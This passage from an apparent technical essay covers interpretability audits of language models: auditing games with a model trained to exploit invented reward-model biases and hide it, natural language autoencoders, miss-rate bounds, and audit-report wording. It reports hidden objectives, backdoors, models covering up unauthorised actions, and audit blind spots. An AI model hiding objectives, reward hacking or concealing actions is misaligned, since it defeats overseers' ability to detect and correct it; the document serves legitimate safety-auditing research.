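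Adolfi and colleagues also find efficient algorithms for less demanding questions. For a single input, an auditor can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining neurons reproduce the output, and at least one of them is necessary. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron, but the resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest possible one.

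These hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find. They do mean that any general method has to limit the question, the networks or the inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated methods that find circuits with provable guarantees. Such a guarantee can support a precise claim about one circuit, but proving that the circuit explains one behaviour doesn't rule out others.

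### A model with a planted objective

The best evidence on how well audits of language models detect problems comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave this task to four teams. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had access to neither, did not.

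The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Part of its training text described an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 mistaken preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

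Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. This suggests the SAE helped mainly as a way to search the training data. An auditor may not have that data, and a real hidden objective may not come from a few incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove this dependence. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds activations, as an SAE does, but from a written explanation instead of a list of feature strengths. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into text z. Another, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation R(z). Training reduces the average of

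‖h − R(z)‖².

Both start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from another model's summaries of text, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. The NLA can then account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the invented documents. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use different sets of tools. To win, it had to work out that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, not just find the individual habits.

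Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found that the NLA's explanations linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some information about the invented study.

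The SAE revealed features for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. When agents could search the pretraining text, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help further.

### What a 15% success rate is worth

An NLA that raises the success rate fivefold is an advance for investigators, but a clean result from such an audit is still weak evidence of safety. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of models have a hidden objective like this one, and that an audit finds it 15% of the time with no false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to 8.6%. An audit with a 95% success rate would lower it to about 0.6%.

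Repeating the audit could help. If each run independently has a 15% chance of success, ten runs have an 80% chance of at least one success, though someone would still have to recognise the correct report. But the measured rate comes from repeated investigations of one model with one planted objective. For another objective, the chance per run could be zero, in which case more runs would not help.

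The choice of layer can also change what an audit finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The outputs of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but not the underlying idea. An auditor facing an unknown objective would not know which layer to choose.

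NLA explanations sometimes contain false details. Their claims are more often correct when they concern the general theme of a text rather than specifics, or when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they test in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. These examples are good evidence that the explanations had recovered what the model inferred.

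NLAs may miss some of the same features that SAEs miss. A weak feature accounts for very little of an activation's variance, so training hardly rewards an explanation that mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for an implanted backdoor. The number of tokens required also limits how many activations an audit can cover. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining one layer's activations for a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens.

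Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons can also help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in finetuned models. They compared each neuron with its counterpart before finetuning, which narrows the search to what changed. This comparison would not reveal a feature already present in the original model.

### From complete understanding to practical investigation

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved away from this goal. It now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on broader studies of how models think and generalise. Its practical priorities include detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and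 tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the growing number of real incidents to investigate, including models' attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

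Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Neither team gives computational hardness as the reason for the change in these statements, but the change affects what auditors can claim. Investigating a known incident requires recovering features, while auditors can measure a monitor's detection rate. A complete list of features, which could have supported claims that a feature is absent, is no longer the main goal.

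### Sixty planted features

Auditing games would say more about detection power if they used many planted features instead of one objective. Suppose one group plants 60 features in copies of a model and another group, which doesn't know what they are, finds all 60. Let p be the true miss rate. If misses are independent, the chance of finding all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

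The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that their method misses less than about 5% of features like these. The table gives the corresponding bound for other results.

| Features planted | Features missed | Upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

The bound applies to one feature at a time. If a model had 20 dangerous features like those in the test and the miss rate were 4.9%, the auditors would have a 63% chance of missing at least one.

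The calculation also treats the planted features as a random sample of the features the auditors care about. It fails if the auditors adjust their method after seeing the answers, or if the planted features are easier to find than natural ones. Computational gaps make the second problem serious because efficient methods can miss features that exhaustive search would find. For the rare features considered earlier, with a billion activations, efficient methods should find those that account for at least about 1.2% of the variance along their own direction, while exhaustive search should find those that account for at least about 0.3%.

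If all 60 planted features each accounted for 5% of the variance, a good efficient method might find every one. The same method might miss every feature that accounts for only 0.5%, even though those features are identifiable from the data. The 4.9% bound would be correct for the features in the test but would not apply to the weaker ones.

Auditors can test for this because they can easily plant weak features, even ones that are hard to find. They could plant 60 features at each of five strengths and report the results separately. If they found all 60 at one strength, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group would be about 7.4% rather than 4.9%, because it allows for five simultaneous claims. If they found none at the lowest strength, they would know roughly where the method stops working.

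The value of such a test also depends on how the features are planted. Adding a direction to recorded activations gives precise control over its strength and frequency, but tests only the search through activations. Finetuning a model to use a new feature is more realistic, though it may leave traces that a naturally learned feature would not. Neither method tests whether an audit would find kinds of features that nobody has thought to plant.

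### Worst cases and ordinary training

Under cryptographic hardness assumptions, some networks provably have certain properties that no efficient algorithm can find, even from the weights. No efficient audit can therefore guarantee that it will detect those properties in every network. An efficient audit that never wrongly cleared a network would have to withhold approval from some harmless ones, because it could not tell them apart from harmful ones.

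Worst-case hardness matters most when an auditor doesn't trust the people who trained the model. Someone who wants to hide a property can deliberately choose a hard case, so an audit method's success at finding ordinary planted features provides little reassurance. If the hardness assumptions hold, more data and better SAEs would not restore a worst-case guarantee.

The argument is much weaker when the auditor knows that the model came from ordinary training. Gradient descent isn't designed to defeat the auditor, and it has difficulty learning some of the structures that are hardest to find, such as large parities. Cammarata gives an encouraging example from InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements in design, with the same model size and training data. The difficulty was therefore not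 fundamental, but came largely from the network's design and weak tools.

However, features can be hard to find even if no one hid them. The estimates for weak or balanced features assumed no adversary, but they covered only searches through unlabelled activations. It is unknown whether ordinary training produces features that remain hard to find even when the search also uses labels and weights.

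Training can also become adversarial by accident. If developers keep retraining a model until an auditing tool finds nothing, they may select for problems the tool misses. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developers used the same tool during training, and keep some tests that the developers have never seen.

The worst-case results are a good reason not to promise that a model of unknown origin has no hidden dangerous property. Audits of ordinary models can still provide useful evidence if their detection rate has been measured on suitable features. That testing is necessary because features can be hard to find even when nobody has tried to hide them.

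### How to word the result

An audit report should describe the features in the test, the information and computing power available, and the measured miss rate. For the example of 60 planted features, suitable wording would be:

> We searched one billion activations from one layer and found no feature we judged dangerous. In a blind test, the same method found all 60 planted features, each present on 0.1% of inputs and accounting for 5% of the variance along its own direction. We are 95% confident that the method misses less than 5% of features like these. We have no estimate for weaker features, other layers, other kinds of input, or features that someone deliberately hid. This search does not rule out dangerous features in the model.

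For each feature they find, auditors should state which experiments showed that the model uses it. If they have a certificate, they should state the exact property it covers, the inputs for which it holds, and any unproved assumptions it relies on.
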